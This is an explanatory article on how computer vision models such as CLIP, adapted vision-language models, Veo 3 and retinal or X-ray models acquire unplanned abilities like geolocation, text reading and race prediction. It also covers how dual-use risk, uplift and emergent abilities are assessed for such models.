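# Unplanned uses of computer vision and how their dual-use risk is assessed

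## What vision models are trained to do, and what dual use means

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. For most of the field's history, each vision system did one task, which its developers fixed in advance by choosing the labels in its training data. Newer models can do many tasks that their developers never chose. OpenAI trained CLIP, an early example released in 2021, only to match images with the text that accompanies them on the internet. Yet if a user gives CLIP a holiday photograph and a list of countries, it picks the right country far more often than chance. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, report that they noticed this ability during development and then built a dataset to measure it.

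Laws and safety reviews often start from a system's intended use. That approach is harder to apply to models such as CLIP, whose ability to recognise places can help an archivist catalogue old photographs or a stalker find a victim.

### The standard vision tasks

In classification, a model assigns a whole image to one category from a list, such as "dog" or "traffic sign". In detection, it labels each object in the image and marks the object's location with a rectangle called a bounding box. In segmentation, it labels every pixel, which yields the outline of, for example, a tumour or a road. In optical character recognition (OCR), it converts the letters and digits in an image into characters that a computer can search.

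The form of a model's output affects how it could be misused. A system needs boxes or outlines to follow a person through a crowd, and a label for the whole scene is little help. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras. It chose the right description of the scene, from at least six options, 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when they added a description close to the right one, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white car. On small details, such as whether a person was standing in the corner, CLIP did about as well as guessing. They had not designed it for detection or segmentation, and they concluded that it had limited use for some surveillance tasks. That conclusion about one 2021 model applies poorly to models that answer in free text, which can describe a scene, a position or a string of characters equally well.

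### Vision encoders and vision-language models

A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into numbers that other parts can use. A typical encoder cuts the image into small patches and produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each patch. Developers can use the same embeddings for different tasks, for example by attaching a small classifier that outputs labels or another component that outputs boxes around objects.

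A vision-language model, also called a multimodal model, takes images and text together and answers in text. Most such models consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between them called a projector. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give a compact account of how the parts fit. The encoder E turns an image x into patch embeddings, V = E(x). The projector P converts each of these into the format in which the language model represents words, Z = P(V). The language model f then receives the converted patches, followed by the question q, and assigns a probability to each possible answer a:

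p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here emb(q) is the question in the language model's number format, and the square brackets mean that the two sequences are joined end to end. The language model processes the patches the same way it processes words.

*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two stages in which developers usually train a vision-language model. They first train only the projector, then train the projector and language model together on instructions that involve images. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, using it to connect the encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a language model from a different family that could not process images. The encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the projector has about 50 million, and GLM-5.2 has 743 billion.

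The combined model correctly answered 56.8% of the questions on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions that come with images. When Lee and colleagues removed the images, it still scored 42.3%, against 12.2% for random guessing. Much of the model's apparent visual skill on this test therefore comes from knowledge of the subject and clues in the wording. On questions that require comparing several images, it scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them. The training data contained only single images, and nearly half of the responses to these questions never reached a readable answer.

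Lee and colleagues also examined where in the model recognition happens. When they used a common inspection method on a picture of a dog on grass, the concept "dog" appeared to form midway through the language model. When they used a second method, which corrects for how later layers transform the numbers, it appeared much earlier. A simple classifier using only the projector's output could separate object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. On this evidence, the encoder and projector do most of the recognising, and the language model puts the result into words and reasons about it. This finding comes from one family of experiments and may not hold for models whose parts were trained together.

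### Zero-shot use, fine-tuning and open weights

A model works zero-shot when it does a task without training on examples of that task. With CLIP, the user writes a short description of each category, the model scores how well each description matches the image, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Radford and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy with this procedure on ImageNet, a standard classification test. That matches the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older model trained on the test's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP used. A person can therefore make a new classifier by writing a few sentences of English, without any training data.

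Zero-shot ability is uneven. CLIP did poorly at spotting tumours in images of lymph nodes, at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Its ImageNet score alone would have given little reason to expect this.

When zero-shot use falls short, a developer can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. This can require few resources. Lee and colleagues trained their projector on 1,000 examples of visual correspondence (finding the same point in two pictures), and accuracy on a separate test rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Overall accuracy on 13 other visual tasks did not fall. Fine-tuning improved other skills less. For example, training on jigsaw puzzles added only six points.

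Both kinds of adaptation go further when the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. In the GLM-5.2 experiment, a safety reviewer who examined the original model on its own would have had no image input to test, but another group then added one by training a part that is tiny beside the original. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that once a model's weights are widely available, its developer has very few options for withdrawing it or preventing changes to it.

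### Unplanned and non-obvious uses

An unplanned use of a model is one that is in neither its training objective nor its developer's stated purpose. People often call these uses non-obvious, but that word covers several situations that call for different responses.

A use is unintended if the developer did not aim for it. CLIP's ability to recognize places was unintended, and so was its ability to read text, which Radford and colleagues also noticed partway through the project.

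A use is untested if whoever assessed the risks did not check for it. Both of these CLIP abilities were tested, since the developers later measured them and published the results. Conversely, a company may intend a use that an outside reviewer never tests.

A use may also be hidden, meaning that people cannot see in the image what the model relies on. If a model could infer a fact about a patient from a scan in which a radiologist sees no sign of it, that use would be hidden even if the developer had planned and tested it. Reading a number plate from a photograph is not hidden, because people can see the digits.

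More testing helps with untested uses if someone thinks of the right test. It helps less with hidden uses, where the harm falls on the people in the picture. Someone who blurs a street sign before posting a photograph removes the clue a human would use to work out the location, but cannot know which other clues remain.

### Dual use, from export control to biology

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term is narrower in export control, where governments try to keep certain goods from hostile forces without stopping ordinary trade in them. Under the American rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Commission's definition, given in the *Issues in Science and Technology*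 article *The Limits of Dual Use*, covers items, including software, with both civil and military uses. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government guide, gives as one example a machine tool that could be used in an ordinary factory or in the nuclear field.

Export control depends on lists of dual-use items. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), a study of the international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, identifies three assumptions behind the practice: that governments know whom to direct controls against, that they can control the transfer of technology across borders, and that they can define the items. A vision model makes all three harder to rely on, because its users may be anyone, an open-weight model can be downloaded across borders, and a description of the model need not mention the use that causes concern.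 Governments have nonetheless extended export control to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an American licence requirement for transfers of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreign persons.

The life sciences gave "dual use" a broader meaning. *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* (Lentzos, 2015) starts from the arms-control meaning and connects it with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. But much of the concern in biology is about knowledge, and a published method is harder to stop at a border than a machine. The Conversation reported on a scientific meeting where participants considered security classification, restraint by scientists in what they communicate, and export controls, but reached no firm conclusion. Issues in Science and Technology describes the older sense of dual use as mainly strategic and the newer one as mainly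 moral.

There is disagreement about how broadly to define dual use in the moral sense. *Concept of Dual Use*, a chapter in a series on ethics, compares several definitions. The narrowest contrasts military with civilian purposes. A broader one contrasts benefit with harm by weapons of mass destruction, and the broadest, which the chapter favours, also includes harm by other weapons and large-scale harm without any weapon. Even the broadest would exclude a stalker who uses a vision model to find one person. The definition adopted here includes that case, but it also makes cars and kitchen knives dual-use. The label is therefore little help in deciding how worried to be, and assessors need other concepts for that.

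### Threat models and uplift

A threat model explicitly describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. In its guidelines, NIST calls this a threat profile and asks developers to write such profiles before they train a model. For example, a person who wants to track someone else's car must obtain images of the street, read the number plates in them, connect a plate with its owner, and act on the result. A model that reads text helps with the second step. If the person can't get the images or the register of owners, a better model changes little. NIST says more generally that harms to public safety often require a chain of tasks, and that a model may assist with only some of them.

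Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other means available. If 30 in 100 people succeed with existing tools and 35 succeed with the model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, regardless of the model's own score. NIST uses the related term "marginal risk" for the misuse risk that a model adds.

CLIP shows why the comparison has to be made task by task. Radford and colleagues tested it on naming celebrities from photographs, and it was right 59.2% of the time with 100 possible names and 43.3% with 1,000. That was high for a model with no special training on faces, but commercial face recognition was already much better, so CLIP offered little to anyone who could obtain a commercial system. Radford and colleagues thought CLIP might matter more for unusual kinds of surveillance that had no specialised model or dataset, because it removed the need to collect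 training data and could lower the skill required.

### Why a component is harder to classify than a product

An assessor needs a specific task to measure uplift or build a threat model, and a finished product usually has one. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system built to predict one outcome has an obvious target for evaluation, a limited range of inputs, and known answers that different testers can check it against. The developer and customer often build such a system together and can foresee most of the ways it might do harm.

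The same vision encoder may be used in a screen reader for blind people or in a camera that logs number plates. Radford and colleagues used the term "omni-use" for abilities, such as reading text, that serve many purposes like these. A regulator who wants to classify the encoder itself can only go by technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm.

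The encoder in the GLM-5.2 experiment has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than NIST's guidelines require for a dual-use foundation model, which must have, among other things, at least tens of billions. The language model exceeds that minimum many times over but cannot process an image without the encoder. NIST acknowledges that smaller models can also be misused but leaves them outside the scope of the document. Definitions based on output can also exclude an encoder. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Singapore's framework for generative AI does not cover a general model that generates no content, and an encoder on its own generates only numbers.

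Responsibility is also hard to divide. American product liability law generally holds the supplier of a part liable only if the part is defective, if its integration makes it defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial role in the integration. Wang and colleagues argue that this rule assumes the part stays distinct inside the product. Fine-tuning alters the part, so a court may be unable to tell whether a behaviour came from the original developer or from the company that adapted the model.

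They prefer to regulate applications and consequences, with technical thresholds as a last resort for severe risks. They still hold the original developers responsible, who are few and control what they release. The proposal is sensible for uses that a regulator can name, but it helps less before release, when a developer must decide whether to publish a component whose most troubling application may not exist yet.

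## How a model trained on captions came to do other tasks

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to produce each caption word for word. It learned slowly, since many different captions can fit the same picture. A simpler model that predicted a caption's words but not their order learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. They then trained the model to match images with captions instead, which made learning about four times faster again. They chose this method for its efficiency, but CLIP also learned to read signs and recognise countries.

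### Contrastive training step by step

Researchers call this kind of matching contrastive training. It works on one batch of image-caption pairs at a time, and CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding of the same length. The training program then calculates the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every caption embedding in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

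Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j. The program converts these similarities into probabilities:

p(caption j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. There is a matching formula for the probability of each image given a caption, in which the sum runs over the images. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, combines the two:

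L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log p(caption i | image i) + log p(image i | caption i) ]

The loss is low when every image gives a high probability to its own caption and every caption to its own image.

Suppose there are only two captions, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the right one and 0.20 with the wrong one. At a temperature of 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 0.73. At 0.01, the exponents become 30 and 20, and the probability rises to about 0.99995. If the similarities were swapped, the image's share of the loss would be about 1.3 at the higher temperature and about 10 at the lower one. At a low temperature, most of the loss therefore comes from cases where a wrong caption scores close to the right one or above it. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but did not let it fall below 0.01.

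Batch size helps explain why CLIP learned so much besides the names of objects. In a batch of 32,768 captions, dozens may mention a dog, so recognising the dog in an image isn't enough to identify its caption. The loss doesn't specify which features of the image to use, so the encoders can lower it by distinguishing backgrounds when one caption mentions a beach and another a kitchen, or by reading a shop sign when a caption repeats the name on it.

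*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes the reading ability to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. It mainly examined LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs, because it is large and widely used. However, CLIP did not learn from this collection. The makers of LAION-2B used CLIP to decide which pairs to keep, which may have favoured pairs whose captions repeat the visible text.

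### Turning the comparison into a classifier

For zero-shot classification, CLIP uses the same formula but replaces the batch of captions with the user's descriptions of the possible answers. The descriptions can name dog breeds, types of building or individual people, and changing them requires no further training.

Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a dog" worked better than "dog" alone, probably because captions are rarely single words. This template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Better wording and averaging over many templates together raised it by almost five points.

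The choice of labels matters more, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and some label always comes first, even if none fits. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and the names of several animals. For children aged 3 to 9, CLIP chose a crime-related or animal label 35.0% of the time. When the researchers added the label "child", the rate fell to 4.3%. The model was the same in both tests, so a reviewer who examines only the model can't know how a classifier built from it will behave.

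### What CLIP could and could not do

Radford and colleagues compared this kind of classifier with one trained on labelled examples, using image features from the older ResNet-50 model. CLIP did better on 16 of 27 datasets without using the labelled examples. Its advantage was large for human actions, at 14.5 points on Kinetics700, a set of video clips showing 700 kinds of action. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because captions contain verbs, whereas the ImageNet labels used to train ResNet-50 are almost all nouns.

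"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a test of reading that used sentences from film reviews turned into pictures of text. A simple classifier using CLIP's image embeddings judged whether each sentence was positive or negative with 80.5% accuracy, about the same as an older method that received the words themselves. CLIP's accuracy was only 51.0% on house numbers in street photographs. On handwritten digits it was 88%, worse than a basic statistical method applied to the raw pixels, and a search of the training data found almost no pictures like these digits. CLIP therefore read well the kinds of text that had many examples on the internet, mostly clean printed text, and read other kinds poorly.

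To test whether CLIP could recognise countries, OpenAI collected photographs whose files recorded GPS coordinates, with equal numbers from 211 countries and territories. CLIP identified the right one about a third of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for random guessing. It did worse than the ResNet-50 classifier on satellite images and German traffic signs, as well as at detecting tumours, counting objects and estimating distances.

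Misuse tests of CLIP gave similarly mixed results. When the options for surveillance images included a nearly right caption, CLIP chose it 40.7% of the time. In those cases it recognised the kind of scene but missed the detail that an investigator or a stalker would want. In the celebrity test, doubling the list from 1,000 names to 2,000 lowered accuracy only from 43.3% to 42.2%. CLIP had learned to link faces with names from ordinary captions, which suggests that it could also name other people who appear often enough in captioned photographs.

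### Video models repeat the pattern

CLIP can only score descriptions that a user supplies, whereas a video model can show an answer in the clip it generates. In 2025 researchers began to test video models on tasks unrelated to film-making. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a Google model that generates video from text and a starting image. They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as to turn all edges into black outlines, and checked whether the eight-second clip contained a solution. The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, which gives them an interest in a good result, but they also published a long list of failures.

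They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the clips themselves. The results varied widely:

| Task for Veo 3 | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 12 |
| Trace the edges in a photograph | 11 |
| Show a small robot driving to a marked area | 7 |
| Show robot hands picking up a hammer naturally | 6 |
| Cover each object in its own colour | 4 |
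| Guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in the right order | 1 |
| Add colour to a black-and-white photograph | 1 |

Most tasks used a single picture, so a high score is evidence that Veo 3 solved that picture reliably but little evidence that it could solve others. The robots exist only in the clips, and Wiedemer and colleagues did not connect the model to a real one.

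Veo 3 was also tested on seven tasks with larger sets of images. On edge detection, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. It found a legal path through 78% of small mazes (five by five cells) in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. Counting the best of ten attempts can overstate a model's ability. In a test that amounted to counting between one and nine animals, Veo 3 reached 93% on this measure, but ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time.

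Veo 3 failed at tying a knot, folding a T-shirt, finding a word in a grid of letters and showing how far away objects are. In one clip, a falling glass landed without breaking and then stood itself upright. The model did worse than chance on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, because it usually rotated or reflected the object along the wrong axis.

Some of these results may come from a separate language model, which Google's service uses to rewrite each instruction before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, which the system completed in 8 of 12 attempts. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone. They did not report this check for most of the other tasks.

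The wording of instructions also had a large effect. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten instructions for completing a symmetrical pattern. On random patterns, the best succeeded 68% of the time and the worst 4%. The model separated objects in a photograph better on a green background than on a white one, possibly because the training videos contained many green screens. They conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. This is right for any single failure, and it makes safety testing harder because a model that fails a dangerous task under one instruction may succeed under another that the tester did not try.

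Later studies reached less optimistic conclusions. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, with six clips per problem. The model found large, distinct objects and drew short paths well, but it lost small objects in clutter and almost always failed on long routes with many branches. They concluded that it was not yet reliable as a reasoner on its own. This is compatible with the 78% on small mazes, since they used harder problems and measured the share of clips that succeeded. *V-ReasonBench* (2025), which compared six video models on four kinds of reasoning, also reports recurring hallucinations, which are objects or events in the clip that have no basis in the starting image.

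Researchers disagree about how video models reach a solution. Wiedemer and colleagues proposed that a video model works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model can work through one in written steps, and called this "chain-of-frames". *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. Models such as Veo 3 use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a clip remains. The study disturbed this process at different points and found that the solution develops mainly across the noise-removal steps, which would mean that watching the finished frames in order does not show the model's reasoning.

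*VGI-Bench* (August 2026) tests video models on everyday procedures with a goal. It also describes VBVR, a project that fine-tuned video models on a large collection of reasoning tasks. Video models may therefore improve at these tasks partly because developers now train for them, in which case the uses would no longer be unplanned.

### Four routes to an unplanned use

These cases suggest four ways in which a vision model can acquire a use that its developer did not plan.

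One way a model can do other tasks is by reusing its learned features. An encoder computes many properties of an image to do its original task, and a small classifier can use the same properties for another. Radford and colleagues attached simple classifiers to CLIP's encoder and to the best encoder trained on ImageNet labels, and CLIP's gave better results on 21 of 27 datasets. On traffic signs it led by 14.7 points. They note that ImageNet has a single label for all street signs, so training on it does not reward telling one sign from another. Captions make finer distinctions, and CLIP's encoder retained them. Developers later built geolocation models on CLIP in this way. An assessor can look for such uses before release by training small classifiers on the encoder's output, which takes little compute, but has to choose which properties to test.

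A model can also use signals in an image that people do not use. Training teaches it to rely on whatever in the pixels helps predict the answer, and some models recover facts from medical scans that doctors do not read from them. An assessor needs the correct answers from a source other than the image to find such a signal. In CLIP's country test, the GPS coordinates provided those answers. Checking against them showed that CLIP was often right, but not which clues it had used.

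The third route is to combine perception with world knowledge. A vision encoder may recognise a warning light on a machine, and a language model may have learned from text what the light means. Together they can diagnose a fault that no captioned photograph shows. The celebrity test is a simple example, in which CLIP connected faces with names. When a developer joins a separate encoder and language model, as Lee and colleagues did with GLM-5.2, testing each part separately can miss what the combination can do.

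Finally, a model can write its own vision software. A language model that writes code can call existing programs for detection or tracking, run the result, read the error messages and make corrections. Language models have written software for drones in this way. Writing code may help even a model with poor vision. In the maze tests by Wiedemer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text characters, but it generally struggled when it received them as pictures. A short program that converts the picture into characters could compensate. What a model can do therefore depends on which tools it can use, so testing it without tools will underestimate its ability.

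### Can anyone predict new abilities?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that abilities often do not grow steadily with model size, which makes it hard for developers to anticipate what larger models will do by measuring small ones. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolation from smaller models cannot predict it. Most of the evidence in the dispute that followed comes from language models, and it may not carry over fully to vision.

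Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the choice of metric can produce the jump. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claim that all-or-nothing metrics produce sudden jumps, while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement in the same models. For example, if a problem has ten steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. As the model gradually improves at each step, the share of problems it solves stays near zero and then rises sharply.

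*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a real case that fits this explanation. Across 19 language models, scores on a set of Korean reasoning problems stayed close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose sharply. A trend fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step. It failed only on the last step, which in one part of the test was a simple division. Since division is hardly a new ability for a large model, the paper attributes the jump to errors that build up over the steps.

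The metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Both still improved abruptly once the loss in the model's initial training fell below a certain level. A developer can often forecast that loss, but would still need to know the level at which a particular ability appears.

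*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. Because training starts from random numbers, some models learn a skill while others trained on the same data with the same settings do not, even when the skill is measured on a continuous scale. The chance of learning the skill may rise smoothly as models grow, even if performance seems to jump when only one model is trained at each size. Training many large models is too expensive, so the study used small models and large ones with some of their parameters reset. If the result holds for full-size models, a developer could at best estimate the probability that the next model will have a given ability.

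Some forecasts have nonetheless worked. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth rise looks like a jump when researchers compare only five models of very different sizes. The paper used more models to examine four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. Its forecasts, based on models that did only slightly better than guessing, often correctly predicted where performance would rise sharply.

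The metric argument is a persuasive explanation of many published graphs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the main challenge to emergence. It is less reassuring about misuse. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For someone who needs all ten steps of a task to work, the pass-or-fail measure is the relevant one, and the jump is real. The finer measure can give a warning while the task still fails.

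Radford and colleagues trained five versions of one CLIP design, the largest with 44 times as much computing power as the smallest, and tested them on 36 datasets. The average error fell smoothly as computing power increased. Scores on single tasks were much noisier, and Radford and colleagues could not tell whether this came from random variation between training runs or from tasks on which more computing power sometimes made the model worse. A developer could have predicted from the smaller versions that the next CLIP would be better on average, but would have had much less confidence in predicting how well it would recognise countries. That prediction would also have required a test of country recognition, which Radford and colleagues built only after they noticed the ability.

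## Medical images that reveal more than doctors look for

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, mainly to find eye disease. Researchers have trained models to estimate a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and risk of a heart attack from the same photographs. Other models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do.

### Retinal photographs

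In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, nearly all at Google, trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The other 48,101 had joined UK Biobank, a British research study that also recorded their health and habits. The researchers used Inception-v3, a standard image-recognition network with 22 million parameters. They followed an earlier group's procedure for training a network to detect diabetic eye disease, but trained theirs to predict facts such as age and blood pressure instead.

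They tested the result on 12,026 other UK Biobank patients and 999 other EyePACS patients. For each quantity, they compared the model's average error with the error from guessing the group's average for everyone. They also made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a prediction:

| Quantity | Model's average error | Error from guessing the average | Maps that highlighted blood vessels |
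|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.3 years | 7.1 years | 95% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg | 98% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.4 mmHg | 7.8 mmHg | 29% |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 78% |
| Body mass index | 3.3 | 3.6 | 1% |

The model estimated age well, but its estimates of body mass index were hardly better than guessing. Its estimates of systolic blood pressure stopped rising at about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the highest pressures.

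For yes-or-no traits, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Poplin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for current smoking.

They also trained a model to predict major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, with wide uncertainty because only 105 patients in the test group had such an event. SCORE, a risk calculator that European doctors already use, reached 0.72, as did the two combined. Age alone gave 0.66. The photograph therefore seems to have added little to what a doctor can learn by asking a few questions and measuring blood pressure. It could still help where that information is missing. Poplin and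 colleagues cite an American patient registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had the data needed to calculate a ten-year risk score.

The attention maps came from smaller networks that the researchers trained separately for each prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps per prediction without knowing which prediction each was for. They agreed that the maps for age, smoking and systolic pressure mostly highlighted blood vessels, and that those for sex most often highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This fits what doctors know about the effects of age and blood pressure on vessels. But the maps are weak evidence, because they show which parts of an image a network relied on, not which features it used there, and they describe a different network from the one that produced the scores. Maps that clearly highlighted vessels also did not guarantee good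 predictions. The model explained 32% of the variation in diastolic pressure, for which the maps were mostly vague, and only 9% of the variation in HbA1c, for which most maps highlighted vessels.

### RETFound and later tests

Poplin and colleagues needed the correct answer for every training picture. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this labelling with a model called RETFound. They trained one version on 904,170 retinal photographs and another on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. Most of the images came from people with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

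RETFound learned by filling in missing parts of images. As *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes, the training program cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The program hides about 75% of them, and the model, which has about 300 million parameters, predicts their pixels from the rest. If M is the set of hidden patches, x_i a hidden patch and x̂_i the model's version of it, the loss is in essence

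L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

The training images need no labels because the model learns by predicting hidden pixels. To do this well, it must learn what retinas look like, including where vessels run and how damage changes them. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for particular diseases, using Moorfields images linked to hospital admissions across England. Fine-tuning reuses features the model has already learned, as researchers did when they attached small classifiers to CLIP.

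RETFound scored AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94 on three datasets of diabetic eye disease. Its AUCs were lower for predicting illness elsewhere in the body within three years: 0.79 for heart failure, 0.75 for stroke, 0.74 for heart attack and 0.67 for Parkinson's disease. For heart attacks, it identified 70% of the patients who went on to have one and correctly cleared 67% of those who did not. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 people were going to have a heart attack in the next three years, the model would flag 70 of them and 3,267 of the others. About 2% of the flagged group would have a heart attack, compared with 1% of everyone, which is too small a difference to justify treatment by itself.

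Later evidence is stronger for eye disease than for disease elsewhere in the body. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology*, from October 2025, reports that models detected 88% to 96% of retinal disease and correctly identified 85% to 93% of healthy eyes. Several also scored high on data from other sources. For heart failure, stroke and Parkinson's disease, the review repeats the AUCs that Zhou and colleagues published. RETFound's advantage over older networks depends on the task. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* reports that RETFound was about as accurate as ResNet-50 at detecting features such as fatty deposits under the retina.

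### Race in X-rays and other scans

Poplin and colleagues set out to predict the facts in their table. A diagnostic model might also pick up a fact that nobody asked for, which would be more troubling. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) investigated whether this happens with race. People usually cite the study as Gichoya et al., after the first author of the 2022 journal version. Earlier studies had found that some diagnostic models work less well for some racial groups. This was puzzling because the models received only the scans, and radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in them.

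The study used patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry. They trained models on three collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals, each with between 64,740 and 113,818 patients. The models identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers tested each model on the other two collections, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients but fell as low as 0.89 for Asian patients.

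Other scans gave somewhat lower results. The AUC was 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.96 on chest CT scans, but 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from two other sources. The preprint reports two figures each for mammograms (0.84 and 0.91) and hand X-rays (0.87 and 0.91). Banerjee and colleagues also mention an earlier model for knee arthritis that could not identify race, so the ability may not extend to every kind of scan.

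They then tried to explain the result. If the models were using some known difference between groups, that difference alone should predict race fairly well, or removing it from the image should lower the score. Neither happened:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
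| Different illnesses | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Denser bones | Cap the brightness of the X-rays | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| A mark in one part of the image | Black out any one-ninth of the X-ray | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Fine detail | Shrink the X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |

The models also did well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and they did about equally well for men and women and across age groups. A model that received only one-ninth of each X-ray scored 0.87 or 0.88 with a piece from the top row, but 0.60 with the bottom-centre piece.

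Another set of tests separated broad shapes from fine texture. When a filter kept only the broad shapes, the models still predicted race well until the image was visibly blurred. When a filter kept only the fine texture, they predicted it well even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The models did better than chance even on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise to the test images reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring them reduced it to 0.64–0.72.

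Banerjee and colleagues could not say which features the models used to predict race. Their tests ruled out each explanation on its own, but they accept that many weak clues could add up to a strong prediction. Removing race from the images would require removing all of these clues at once, and they found no way to do so that left an image useful for diagnosis.

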